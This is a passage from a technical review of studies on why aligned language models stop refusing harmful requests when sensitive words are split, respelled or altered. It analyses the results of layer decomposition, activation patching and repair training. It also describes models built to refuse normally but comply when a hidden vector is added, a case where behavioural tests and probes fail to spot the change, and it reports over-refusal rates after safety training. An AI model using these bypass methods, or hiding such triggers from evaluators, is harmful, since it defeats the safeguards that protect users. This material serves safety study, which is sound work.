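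Over 100 prompts per model, the gap separated refused from answered prompts with an AUC of 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.66 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Of 167 answers to altered prompts whose gap had turned negative, 48% contained harmful content. In the rest, the model deflected the request, answered a different question or refused later on. The gap therefore measures whether a model starts to refuse, the part of safety that Qi and colleagues found concentrated in the first few tokens.

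Splitting words turned the gap negative for 80% to 100% of the prompts that five models had refused. The splits were chosen for their effect on the gap, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary typing errors. In a separate test, about 520,000 single-letter changes to harmful prompts all produced different tokens, but only 13% to 25% of them moved the gap by more than one point. The sensitive positions were mostly in safety-related words. Unfamiliar tokens alone are therefore not enough to weaken a refusal.

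### The gap before and after alignment

Li, Wu and Liu also measured the gap in pre-trained and aligned versions of three models, using 50 harmful prompts. The table gives the average gap and, in brackets, the number of prompts with a positive gap. A chat template is the set of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

| Model | Pre-trained, plain text | Pre-trained, chat template | Aligned, chat template |
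|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | +1.6 (41) | −0.3 (17) | +13.6 (49) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.8 (46) | +1.8 (50) | +15.7 (49) |
| Mistral-7B | +2.6 (49) | +2.6 (50) | +9.0 (50) |

The aligned models' gaps were 3.5 to 9 times as large as those of the pre-trained models on plain text. Even the small positive gaps in the pre-trained models may not reflect refusal. Sentences very often begin with "I", while "Sure" and "Okay" are rare outside conversation, so a pre-trained model might favour "I" after a harmless prompt too. Measuring the gap on harmless prompts would show how much of it depends on the prompt being harmful.

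The comparison supports claim D, that later training is responsible for the divergence. It does this by weakening the rival explanation that pre-training leaves unfamiliar fragments with weak associations, which suppress refusals regardless of later training. Li, Wu and Liu argue that this can't be the main cause because the pre-trained models had hardly any refusal signal to suppress. Later training created most of the signal that altered words disrupt.

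This doesn't rule out a contribution from pre-training. A refusal signal created by later training still depends on how the model represents words, which it mostly learned in pre-training. If fragments of a sensitive word have weak representations, the new signal will be weak for them too. Li, Wu and Liu compared the versions only on unaltered prompts, so they can't tell whether the two forms of a request already diverge in the pre-trained model. The difference between the versions also includes the effects of instruction training.

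The chat template complicates the comparison because pre-trained models were trained on little text in that format. Adding it to the pre-trained Qwen lowered the average gap by 1.9 points and cut the number of positive gaps from 41 to 17. Li, Wu and Liu therefore regard plain text as the fairest test of a pre-trained model. But comparing that test with an aligned model's results in the chat template changes both the format and the weights. The main result doesn't depend on the choice of format, because the template's largest effect was 1.9 points, while the aligned versions exceeded the pre-trained ones by at least 6.4 points in either format.

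### Which layers write the refusal

The score of each word is the product of the final hidden state and a vector for that word. The gap is therefore d·h, where h is the final hidden state and d is the refusal word's vector minus the compliance word's vector. (This d comes from the model's output weights, unlike the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues calculated from hidden states.) Each layer l adds an update uₗ to the hidden state, starting from the embedding h₀, so

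gap ≈ d·h₀ + d·u₁ + d·u₂ + … + d·u_L,

where L is the number of layers. The term d·uₗ is layer l's contribution to the gap. The contributions added up to between 65% and 87% of the measured gap. Li, Wu and Liu attribute the remainder to interactions between layers that a simple sum can't capture. One of these is probably the final rescaling step, whose size depends on all the layers together.

Most layers pushed the gap towards compliance, but a few late layers outweighed them. In Qwen-3-4B, only four of 36 layers pushed towards refusal, but one of them, layer 35, added 53 points, more than all the negative contributions combined. Li, Wu and Liu conclude that the refusal signal is concentrated in roughly the last 30% of layers in all five models.

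The phrase "a few late layers" fits Qwen-3-4B better than Llama or Mistral. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal layers are 20–31 of 32 in the main text, but 16–31, half of the model, in an appendix list. Qwen-2.5-7B's are 22–26 of 28 in the main text, but 15, 16, 25 and 27 in the appendix. The boundaries evidently depend on how the researchers defined a refusal layer.

The method also favours late layers by design, because it credits a layer only for moving the hidden state along d, which represents the choice between particular output words. If a middle layer detects harm and records it along another direction, and a late layer then converts that into a high score for "I", the decomposition gives all the credit to the late layer.

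Li, Wu and Liu also checked whether the late layers attend less to sensitive words after the words are split. Attention from the output position to the safety-related tokens fell by 11% to 29% in Gemma and the two Qwen models, but rose by 9% in Llama and 18% in Mistral, even though the gap collapsed in all five. Llama and Mistral apparently received information from the fragments, but not the information needed to start a refusal. Li, Wu and Liu suggest that the feedforward parts of the layers carry much of the signal.

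### Where the damage enters

For activation patching, Li, Wu and Liu ran each model on a canonical prompt and on an altered version of it. They then repeated the altered run, replacing the hidden state at the output position after one layer with the corresponding state from the canonical run. They measured how much of the gap returned:

restoration = (patched gap − altered gap) / (canonical gap − altered gap).

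If the canonical gap is +12, the altered gap is −4 and patching raises the gap to +4, restoration is 8/16, or 50%. They estimated each layer's contribution by subtracting the restoration after the previous layer from the restoration after that layer. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defines the same kind of normalised measure for swapping hidden states between harmful and harmless prompts.

Patching and the decomposition can trace the same failure to different layers. Suppose that layer 14 collects evidence of harm from the prompt and stores it at the output position, and that layer 30 adds 10 points to the gap when that evidence is present. Splitting the sensitive word leaves layer 14 with no evidence to store, so layer 30 adds nothing and the decomposition shows the loss at layer 30. But copying the canonical state after layer 14 restores the whole gap, while copying it after layer 13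 restores none of it. Patching therefore traces the failure to layer 14, since layer 30 works normally when the evidence is present.

Li, Wu and Liu say in their abstract that patching places the disruption in the last 30% of layers, but their layer-by-layer results mostly point to other layers.

| Model | Number of layers | Layers that write the refusal | Layer with the largest recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
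| Qwen-3-4B | 36 | 28–35 | 19 (38% ± 21) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 22–26 | 19 (30% ± 20) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 24–30 | 34 (over 100%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 20–31 | 14 (23% ± 18) |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 22–31 | 9 (20% ± 18) |

Gemma is the only model in which the layer with the largest recovery is clearly within the last 30% of layers. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen-3-4B, it is near the middle or earlier, and in Qwen-2.5-7B it is just below the layers that write the refusal. These results fit the simple model above, in which late layers write the refusal but the damage enters in earlier layers.

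The estimates are too imprecise to identify particular layers. They come from 20 prompts per model, and the interval for Llama's layer 14 runs from 5% to 41%. The highest of 32 noisy estimates also tends to be too high. Li, Wu and Liu acknowledge that they can't distinguish the best layer from the second best in any model.

Another set of patching results in the appendix is harder to reconcile with the stated method. After the last layer, the hidden state at the output position fully determines the scores of the first output token, so restoration should reach 100% there. It should be low in the earliest layers, where the output position still contains little information from the prompt. The reported averages for the same aligned models, based on up to ten prompts each, show the opposite pattern.

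| Model | Layers 1–4 | Layers 9–12 | Layers 13–16 | Layers 17–20 | Layers 21–24 | Layers 25–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 104.9% | 103.2% | 72.5% | 17.0% | 7.4% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 88.2% | 83.0% | 61.2% | 15.3% | 7.8% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 103.6% | 95.1% | 79.9% | 45.0% | 23.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.7% | 100.3% | 100.4% | 89.7% | 47.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 92.9% | 91.0% | 90.0% | 83.8% | 76.6% | 20.7% |

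The figures would make sense if the researchers had copied the hidden states of the prompt's tokens instead of the state at the output position. Canonical states copied into an early layer would still reach the output position through attention and restore the refusal. States copied into a late layer would arrive after the output position had already read the altered prompt. If so, Llama and Mistral gather most of the information that decides a refusal between about layers 13 and 20, and Qwen-2.5-7B gathers it much nearer the output. Llama's range would include layer 17, which Aswal and Jaiswal identified as the critical layer in a closely related model. But this interpretation depends on a guess about the procedure, which the researchers would need to clarify before anyone could rely on the figures.

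Experiments on other refusals also suggest that late layers are only part of the process. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patches the output of one attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) from a prompt the model answered into one it refused. The most effective heads changed the decision in only 3 of 49 cases where the model had wrongly refused a harmless request, and all such changes came from late layers. No head changed any of ten refusals of harmful requests. The paper concludes that refusal is probably spread across many layers, although ten prompts are too few to rule out a modest effect.

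*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that transplanted weights rather than hidden states. Refusal transferred mainly with the feedforward weights, and layers 8–11 repeatedly ranked among the most important in two model families. The paper notes that these results show where a model stores safety-relevant information, not how it computes a refusal. Weights in those layers could affect what the model detects in a request, while much later layers produce the first word of the refusal.

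Even a clean patching result would give limited support to claim C. In the late layers, the hidden state at the output position already reflects the decision to refuse, so copying it restores the refusal whether or not the representation of harm was damaged. Patching in the middle layers is more informative. A useful control would copy the state from an unrelated harmful request. If that restored the gap just as well, the patch would supply a general tendency to refuse rather than information that the altered prompt had lost.

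### Patching rewritten requests

The other patching experiment uses the models that Li and colleagues fine-tuned to read artificially rewritten text. They ran a version of Llama-3-8B on each harmful request in both ordinary and rewritten form. While the model answered the rewritten request, they replaced some of its early-layer feedforward and middle-layer attention activations with those from the ordinary request.

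| Training data | Harmful compliance without patching | Harmful compliance with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewritten text only | 52% | 2% |
| One tenth harmful rewritten text | 68% | 8% |

These effects are large and concern whole answers rather than a score at the first token. Li and colleagues interpret them as causal evidence that rewritten requests engage the model's safety processing too weakly. The result does show that the copied activations affect whether the model gives a harmful answer.

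It is less clear whether patching restored refusals, because Li and colleagues report how often the model complied but not how often it refused. Mixing activations from two texts could make the answers incoherent, and an incoherent answer also counts as not harmful. They had harmless counterparts of every request, so they could have tested this by patching ordinary harmless activations into rewritten harmless requests. If the model still answered those requests well, damage to its output would be an unlikely explanation for the drop in compliance. They report no such control and don't specify which layers they patched.

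The unpatched rate of 52% after harmless-only training is higher than the 40.3% average of three runs in the main experiment. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could reflect variation between runs and is small compared with a 50-point reduction.

Replacing early- and middle-layer activations with those from the ordinary request apparently led the remaining layers to produce far fewer harmful answers, without any change to their weights. This large effect fits a loss in the early or middle layers better than a late boundary. If those layers represented both forms of a request in nearly the same way, replacing their activations should make little difference unless later layers amplified small discrepancies. The result also agrees with Li and colleagues' probes, which detected harm less clearly in rewritten text at layers 16–20.

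A late boundary is still possible, because an early patch also changes the activations in later layers. Suppose the early layers represent harm correctly but also carry information about the unusual form of the text, and this information disrupts a late layer. Copying early activations from the ordinary request would remove that information and reduce harmful compliance, even though the failure occurs late. The disruption may also start at a different depth in Aswal and Jaiswal's prompts, which contain far fewer altered words.

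A narrower patch could separate these possibilities for respelled requests. It would replace only the part of the altered run's hidden state that lies along a direction for harm. If harm is already well represented up to layer 17, the patch should have little effect in layers 7–17 and more in the layers above. If respelling weakens the representation of harm earlier, restoring it in the middle layers should bring back refusals.

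## The output-equivalence experiment

Unlike activation patching, Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment changed the model's weights. They froze the layers where their English probes still worked on respelled prompts, retrained only the layers above, and checked whether the model refused more harmful requests. They present the result as causal evidence, so it bears mainly on claim C, that the divergence in hidden states causes the missing refusals.

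### How the training worked

Aswal and Jaiswal started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refuses most harmful requests in plain English. They kept the weights of layers 0–17 fixed and trained layers 18–32, nearly half of the model. They chose this boundary because layer 17 was the critical layer in their probe experiment.

Each training example is a pair of prompts, one in English and one that makes the same request in respelled Hindi–English. A training step has four parts:

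1. The model processes the English prompt and produces scores for the next token. These scores serve as the teacher.
2. The model processes the respelled prompt and produces its own scores, which serve as the student.
3. A loss function measures how far the student's output and hidden states are from the teacher's.
4. The training algorithm adjusts layers 18–32 to reduce the loss, treating the teacher's values as fixed.

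Training pushes the model towards treating the respelled prompt the same way it treats the English one, whether it refuses or answers the English prompt, so nobody has to label a request as harmful or write a refusal.

The total loss is αL_align + βL_distill. Aswal and Jaiswal set α and β to 1 and went through the training data three times. The alignment loss compares hidden states:

L_align = average over layers 18–32 of [1 − cos(h̄_English, h̄_respelled)],

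where h̄ is the average hidden state over a prompt's tokens at one layer. The loss is 0 when the two averages point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

The distillation loss compares outputs:

L_distill = τ² · KL(p_T ‖ p_S), with p_T = softmax(z_English/τ) and p_S = softmax(z_respelled/τ).

Here z is the list of token scores, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The temperature τ, which Aswal and Jaiswal set to 2, makes the probabilities more even, so less likely tokens have more influence on training. This also weakens the training signal, and the factor τ² compensates for that.

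To see how the distillation loss works, suppose there are only two possible outputs, refusing and complying. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.30 and 0.70. At a temperature of 1, the loss is

0.95 × ln(0.95/0.30) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.70) ≈ 1.10 − 0.13 ≈ 0.96 nats

At a temperature of 2, the teacher's probabilities become about 0.81 and 0.19, and the student's become 0.40 and 0.60. The divergence between them is 0.37 nats (the unit that natural logarithms give), and multiplying by τ² = 4 gives a loss of about 1.47. Training reduces the loss by raising the student's probability of refusing.

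With a harmless request, the same formula instead trains the student to refuse less often. If the teacher refuses with a probability of 0.02 and the student with a probability of 0.30, the loss at a temperature of 1 is about 0.28 nats, and training reduces it by moving the student's probability toward the teacher's. The model therefore learns to tell harmful respelled requests from harmless ones only if the training data contain both kinds.

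### What the description leaves out

Aswal and Jaiswal don't say which prompt pairs they used for training. They had 460 harmful pairs respelled by hand, the 460 harmless pairs from the probe experiment, and 521 harmful AdvBench requests respelled automatically by fine-tuned models. They measured harmful compliance on the 521 automatically respelled prompts and probe transfer on the two sets of 460. Memorisation could therefore partly explain the fall in harmful compliance if they trained on the automatically respelled prompts, or the recovery of the probes if they trained on the hand-respelled ones.

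They also don't specify where in the text they compared the outputs. An English prompt and its respelled version usually have different numbers of tokens, so the tenth token of one doesn't correspond to the tenth token of the other. Averaging solves this problem for the hidden states, but the distillation loss needs matching positions. They could have compared only the predictions for the first token of the response, or appended the same response to both prompts and compared the predictions along it.

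The choice of how many output tokens to match affects how deep the repair could be. Matching only the first would restore the opening of a refusal but might leave the rest of the response unchanged, which is the token-level shallowness Qi and colleagues described. Testing the model by letting it answer freely would not reveal this shallowness.

It is also unclear whether the teacher stayed the same throughout training. Aswal and Jaiswal call it frozen, but their formula only prevents the training algorithm from adjusting weights through the English run. A saved copy of the original model would have fixed outputs, but if the teacher was the model being trained, its English outputs would change with the weights of layers 18–32, and nothing in the loss would keep them close to the original. They don't report the trained model's refusal rate on plain English requests, which would show whether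 its original behaviour survived.

### Which loss restored the refusals

Aswal and Jaiswal also trained the model with each loss alone. The table shows harmful compliance and relevance (the share of non-refusals that were on topic) on the 521 automatic prompts.

| Training of layers 18–32 | Harmful compliance | Relevance | English probes on respelled prompts in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.94 | Fail |
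| Hidden-state alignment only | 0.40 | 0.42 | Work |
| Output matching only | 0.19 | 0.86 | Work |
| Both | 0.22 | 0.91 | Work |

Output matching alone lowered harmful compliance by 27 percentage points. (The paper once gives the final rate as 0.18, but its reported 59% reduction fits 0.19.) If the original model complied with the plain-English AdvBench requests at about the 0.06 rate it had on the other English prompts, output matching closed about two thirds of the compliance gap between respelled and plain requests. Aswal and Jaiswal don't report that English rate or the trained model's harmful compliance on the hand-respelled prompts.

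The automatic prompts also test phonetic respelling less faithfully. Aswal and Jaiswal note that the automatic method sometimes damaged sensitive words too heavily or made random changes that don't resemble phonetic spelling. Some of the remaining failures may therefore involve text the model can't read properly.

Harmful compliance was 0.19 with output matching alone and 0.22 with the alignment loss added. Aswal and Jaiswal suggest that the two losses competed, but sampling error alone could produce a difference this small. With 521 prompts, a rate of 0.19 has a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.22, not counting variation between training runs. The results come from one model, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

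Hidden-state alignment alone did much worse. Harmful compliance fell by only six points, and relevance fell from 0.94 to 0.42, so most of the answers that weren't refusals didn't address the request.

Even the six-point drop may not reflect more refusals. If every harmful answer was on topic, the trained model must have answered at least 95% (0.40/0.42) of the prompts and refused at most 5%. By the same calculation, the untrained model could have refused up to 51%. Since the judging model rated harm and relevance separately, it may have counted some off-topic answers as harmful, in which case the refusal rates could be higher than these limits. Refusal counts for each version would show whether refusals increased, but the paper gives only the two rates in the table.

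### Similar hidden states with opposite decisions

A model can make two hidden states very similar by the cosine measure while keeping the difference that decides whether it refuses. Take the vectors (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1), and suppose that the model refuses when the third coordinate is positive. Their cosine similarity is

(10 × 10 + 0 × 0 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98.

The alignment loss is therefore only 0.02, although one vector leads to a refusal and the other to an answer. The large first coordinate dominates the comparison. Matching other, larger coordinates would reduce the loss much more than correcting the third, so the training signal to correct the third is weak.

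The same example shows how a probe's accuracy can recover even if the refusals don't. If the first coordinate is large for harmful requests and small for harmless ones, a probe that reads it will correctly label both vectors as harmful, but whether the model refuses depends on another coordinate, which the probe doesn't read.

Averaging hidden states over the prompt can also hide the difference. The model predicts the first token of its response from the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. In a 40-token prompt, that position makes up one fortieth of the average, so the two averages can be nearly identical even when the hidden states at the last position differ.

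Aswal and Jaiswal give a similar explanation, suggesting that training aligned the hidden states in directions that the model's safety processing doesn't use. They didn't test this, but they could by measuring the refusal direction at the last prompt token before and after training. If they are right, the respelled prompts should still score low along that direction in the version trained only on hidden states.

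The loss of relevance shows that training damaged the model's answers. The alignment loss allows such damage because it rewards similar hidden states whether or not the late layers can still turn them into sensible text. A model could even reach a loss of zero by giving every prompt the same hidden state. That did not happen here, since the probes still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but training may have removed many of the finer distinctions that a good answer needs. Output matching discourages this damage because the student has to reproduce the teacher's predictions.

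This result weakens the probe curve as evidence for claim C. Before training, the English probes failed in the late layers (18–32) and the model failed to refuse, which suggested that the probe failure might explain the missing refusals. Hidden-state alignment corrected what the probes measured, but this was not enough to restore refusals, since the model still gave harmful answers to 40% of the prompts.

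Aswal and Jaiswal acknowledge this limitation but argue that output matching confirms the causal link, because it restored both the refusals and the probes. However, both improvements could be separate effects of making the model process respelled prompts more like English ones. For example, respelled Hindi–English text might shift the scores of all prompts past the probe's threshold. Training could remove that shift even if the shift had not contributed to the missing refusals.

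The result doesn't rule out claim C either. Because the alignment loss damaged the model's answers, it may also have disrupted the layers that turn a recognised harm into a refusal. A more selective test would restore only the direction in the hidden state that the probe reads. If relevance stayed high and the model still complied, that would be much stronger evidence that the probe's direction doesn't control refusal.

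### Where the repair was and where the fault was

Aswal and Jaiswal conclude that output matching is "both necessary and sufficient" for recovering safety behaviour. Their experiment supports a limited form of sufficiency. Training layers 18–32 to match outputs prevented more than half of the harmful answers to these prompts. The layers below did not change, so their output must already have contained whatever information the trained layers used.

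That information may not have been about harm. If the training data contained only harmful pairs, the late layers could have learned the simpler rule of refusing any request in respelled Hindi–English. This would reduce compliance with harmful requests even if the layers did not detect harmful content, but it would also cause the model to refuse harmless requests (over-refusal).

Aswal and Jaiswal didn't measure over-refusal. Relevance doesn't measure it either, because it excludes refusals and they calculated it only on harmful requests. A model that refused every harmless respelled request could still have a relevance of 0.86 in their table. They already had 460 harmless respelled prompts from the probe experiment, so they could have counted how many of these the trained model refused.

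The claim that output matching is "necessary" is harder to defend. Aswal and Jaiswal compared it with only one alternative, aligning averaged hidden states. Output matching worked and this alternative didn't, but there are other ways to restore refusals. When Li and colleagues added refusals of artificially rewritten requests to Llama's training data, harmful compliance with such requests fell to 8.3%, without matching outputs between the original and rewritten requests.

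The experiment also can't show that the late layers caused the original failure, because later layers can compensate for damage in earlier ones. Suppose layer 17 gives harmful English requests a harm score of 10, harmful respelled requests a score of 6, and harmless requests a score of 0. A probe with a threshold of 5 classifies all of them correctly. But the later layers trigger a refusal only when the score is above 8, so the model answers the respelled requests.

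In this example, respelling weakens the signal in the early layers, and the late layers treat every score as they do in English. Training could still repair the model by lowering the late threshold from 8 to 3. The model would then refuse the harmful respelled requests, even though the problem began in the early layers.

Patching results give reason to take this possibility seriously. Li, Wu and Liu had traced the largest recovery in Llama-3.1-8B, though imprecisely, to layer 14, one of the layers Aswal and Jaiswal froze. Li and colleagues had prevented most harmful answers to rewritten requests by replacing only early- and middle-layer activations. If changes at either depth can prevent harmful answers, then preventing them with a change at one depth doesn't identify the source of the failure.

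The experiment lacks a control model in which only layers 1–17 are trainable. If this model recovered as many refusals under the same output-matching loss, the original result would provide little evidence about which layers are at fault. If it recovered far fewer, the case that the fault lies in the late layers would be stronger, provided that both versions had similar numbers of trainable weights and amounts of training.

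Researchers could also vary the layer at which training starts. If the decline in probe transfer between layers 17 and 24 causes the missing refusals, training only layers 25–32 might repair less than training layers 18–32, because the divergence would already be complete by layer 25. If both repaired the refusals equally well, starting at layer 18 would have no special importance for the repair.

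This experiment can't test claim D, that safety fine-tuning created the divergence, because Aswal and Jaiswal started from the aligned model and never trained or tested the pre-trained one. The result does fit the weaker form of the claim, that the original safety training failed to extend refusals to respelled text. Output matching uses no refusal labels, but a harmful pair works much like a refusal example that the model generates itself, since the model refuses the English prompt and is trained to reproduce that refusal for the respelled one.

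### Equal outputs and different hidden states

Aswal and Jaiswal infer from the probes' recovery that producing identical outputs "requires building similar internal representations". This is nearly true of the final hidden state, but it doesn't follow for the middle layers, where different hidden states can lead to the same output.

In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) built models with this property by training aligned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Each model learned to keep refusing harmful requests in normal use but to comply when the researchers added a fixed vector to its hidden states at one middle layer. The vector pointed from the aligned model's average hidden state towards that of a version trained to give harmful answers. Its length was 6% of the average length of a hidden state at that layer.

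The training combined several losses. One raised the probability of refusals in normal use, and another raised the probability of harmful answers when the vector was present. A third pulled the hidden state at the last prompt token towards that of the harmful version. A KL term of the same form as Aswal and Jaiswal's kept the modified model's outputs close to the original's.

The table compares the original and modified models. All rows except the last give the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled.

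| Test | Gemma, original / modified | Llama, original / modified | Qwen, original / modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal use | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.13 / 0.05 |
| Fixed vector added at the chosen layer | 0.00 / 0.96 | 0.08 / 0.83 | 0.17 / 0.88 |
| Optimised vectors with a similar size limit | 0.03 / 0.54 | 0.09 / 0.86 | 0.48 / 0.82 |
| Steps of harmful training needed to reach 0.80 | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

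In normal use, the modified models were at least as safe as the originals. The fixed vector's effect is unsurprising, since the researchers trained the models to respond to it. The optimised vectors are better evidence of a wider weakness, because the search for them did not use the trained direction. Random vectors of the same size raised compliance to no more than 0.07 in the modified models.

The study gives a real counterpart to the cosine example. Adding a vector 6% as long as a hidden state leaves the cosine similarity above 0.998, whatever the vector's direction. Aswal and Jaiswal's alignment loss would change by less than 0.002, yet adding a vector of this size to the modified Gemma raised harmful compliance from 0.00 to 0.96. The same vector had no effect on the original Gemma, so the size of a change in hidden states doesn't by itself predict its effect on refusals.

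A probe also failed to distinguish the modified models from the originals. Jiang and colleagues trained it on the original models to separate refusals from harmful answers, using hidden states averaged over the response, and its AUC was almost exactly 1 on both sets of models. The difference was at the last token of the prompt, where the modified models' hidden states resembled those of the harmful versions through the middle layers and moved back towards those of the originals only near the output. Aswal and Jaiswal's probes also use averaged hidden states, so they might miss such a difference too.

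To test whether these hidden states could affect behaviour, Jiang and colleagues copied the modified models' activations at the chosen layer into the original models. Harmful compliance rose from 0.00 to 0.17 in Gemma, from 0.02 to 0.55 in Llama and from 0.13 to 0.43 in Qwen. The original models' later layers therefore produced harmful answers from hidden states that had led to refusals in the modified models.

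These models show that equal outputs don't guarantee similar middle layers, but the same may not have happened in Aswal and Jaiswal's experiment. Jiang and colleagues deliberately trained for the internal difference, which output matching doesn't do. They also compared two models on the same prompts, while Aswal and Jaiswal compared two forms of a prompt in one model. When Jiang and colleagues tested four released aligned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, only Qwen2.5-7B showed a clear weakness of this kind. It complied with 16 of 60 requests after a push in the harmful direction and 8 of 60 after a random push.

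Ordinary training can also produce differences, without any loss that rewards them. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of pre-trained Qwen1.5 models at each of three sizes. One version received only safety training on 1,000 examples. The other was first trained on harmful answers to the same 1,000 prompts, then received the same safety training. After training, both versions gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of requests on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

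The researchers then trained both versions on harmful examples and tracked how quickly each stopped refusing. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over three runs.

| Model and earlier training | Before harmful retraining | After 200 examples | After 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, safety only | 0.2% | 18.5% | 26.7% |
| 0.5B, harmful then safety | 0.4% | 25.4% | 29.6% |
| 4B, safety only | 0.2% | 32.9% | 40.7% |
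| 4B, harmful then safety | 0.0% | 44.8% | 41.0% |
| 7B, safety only | 0.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| 7B, harmful then safety | 0.0% | 47.3% | 51.5% |

After 200 examples, the versions with earlier harmful training complied more often at every size. The difference was clearest in the 4B model, at 12 percentage points, but was gone by 800 examples. In the 7B model, it was four points after 200 examples, less than the variation between runs. The retraining apparently reused harmful examples that one version had already seen, which could have helped it relearn them. But the HarmBench requests were separate from the training prompts, so the effect went beyond repeating memorised answers.

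Yang and colleagues also looked for a difference before the retraining. At several points in each refusal, they used a method called a Jacobian lens to translate middle-layer hidden states into their 20 highest-scoring words. A judging model then counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. For instance, "phishing" appeared while a 4B model was refusing to help with deception.

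In one run at each size, the version with earlier harmful training had about 0.10 to 0.12 more such words per list of 20, and all three 95% intervals excluded zero. The difference was close to zero in the first layer and largest in the middle or later layers. With a simpler translation method, it disappeared in the 0.5B model and shrank by more than half in the other two, so its size depends heavily on the method used. Part of the difference could also come from the wording of the refusals, since each version read its own response.

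The behavioural comparison is more useful for judging output matching because it shows that two models can refuse almost every test request and still lose their refusals at different rates under the same later training. In Aswal and Jaiswal's trained model, refusals of respelled requests could similarly match English refusals now but be easier to remove. Further fine-tuning on harmless data would test this. If the model stopped refusing respelled requests well before it stopped refusing plain English ones, output matching would have made its responses to the two forms agree without making the refusals equally durable.

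## Other ways of training that test the claim

If models fail to refuse respelled requests because safety training was narrow and came late, then broader or earlier safety training should make them refuse. Researchers have added altered requests to the training data, trained models to treat clean and altered prompts alike, and started safety training during pre-training. Most of these experiments did not use phonetic respelling, so they are better tests of the general explanation than of Aswal and Jaiswal's version.

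### Adding altered requests to safety training

Li, Wu and Liu found no deliberately altered requests in public safety data, then tested whether adding some would repair refusals. They trained 55 versions of five aligned models. In one set of runs, they altered half of the harmful training prompts in the same ways as the later test prompts and paired them with refusals.

The study compared two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce refusals. Direct preference optimisation used a refusal and a harmful answer to each prompt, and raised the probability of the refusal relative to the harmful answer.

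The researchers then tried up to 200 random alterations of each of 200 harmful requests. They measured over-refusal on 250 safe XSTest prompts in standard spelling. The table gives the results for runs with 1,000 training examples, half of which were ordinary harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful compliance, original | After supervised training | After preference training | Over-refusal, original | After supervised training | After preference training |
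|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 6.0% | 35.5% | 7.2% | 66.8% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 11.2% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 1.5% | 18.0% | 6.0% | 66.8% | 5.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 4.4% | 32.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 8.5% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% | 8.0% |

(The preference-training figures for Gemma come from the paper's main results. An appendix says there was no such run at this scale.)

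Supervised training greatly reduced harmful compliance in Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two thirds of the safe prompts in XSTest. Those prompts resemble unsafe ones, so the models would probably refuse fewer everyday requests. Mistral's harmful compliance fell by less than five points and its over-refusal almost tripled, yet Li, Wu and Liu also count it among the models that supervised training repaired.

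Preference training left over-refusal almost unchanged but did not reliably repair the models. Four repeat runs on a smaller set of preference pairs did not consistently reproduce the seven-point improvement in Mistral, with harmful compliance at 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. More data did not help Llama or Qwen-2.5-7B. The method may have changed the models too little, because its learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change, was 40 times lower than in supervised training. But raising the rate by up to 20 times in Llama still did not bring harmful compliance below 34%.

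### Selective repair and general refusal

A model can become safer by recognising altered harmful requests or by refusing more of everything. Li, Wu and Liu designed a paired test to tell these apart. It starts with prompts that have a positive logit gap, meaning the model favours a refusal word as its first token. A search program inserts spaces one at a time, each at the position that lowers the gap most, until the gap turns negative or the program has inserted 20.

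The researchers ran this search on 50 harmful and 50 safe prompts. Selective repair should make the harmful prompts harder to flip and leave the safe ones as easy to flip as before. If both become harder to flip, training has strengthened refusal regardless of content. The table gives the share of prompts that flipped, before and after supervised training on altered examples.

| Model | Harmful prompts, before | Harmful prompts, after | Safe prompts, before | Safe prompts, after |
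|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 10.0% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.0% | 22.0% | 95.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 100.0% | 6.0% | 100.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.8% | 36.0% | 76.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 78.7% | 55.1% | 63.6% | 66.7% |

Four of the models show general refusal. Only Qwen-3-4B fits selective repair, and the evidence is weak because its harmful compliance fell by just one point. The search also measures only the first token, which can be misleading. In a pilot, Li, Wu and Liu trained models on public data whose preferred answers often partly complied with harmful requests. After this training, the search flipped far fewer harmful prompts, but the models refused only 8% to 17% of harmful requests.

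The models' frequent refusals of safe prompts seem to come mostly from the training method or the balance of the data, rather than from the altered examples. Llama refused 66.8% of safe prompts when half the harmful training prompts were altered, and 67.6% after the same training with all of them clean. The clean training also made it much harder to flip on both harmful and safe prompts. Li, Wu and Liu describe altering only harmful prompts, so a model could also have learned to refuse anything that looked altered. Adding altered harmless requests with helpful answers would discourage this.

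The training method also limits what the experiment can show. Li, Wu and Liu used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it. Ignoring a constant factor, the new matrix is

W′ = W + BA,

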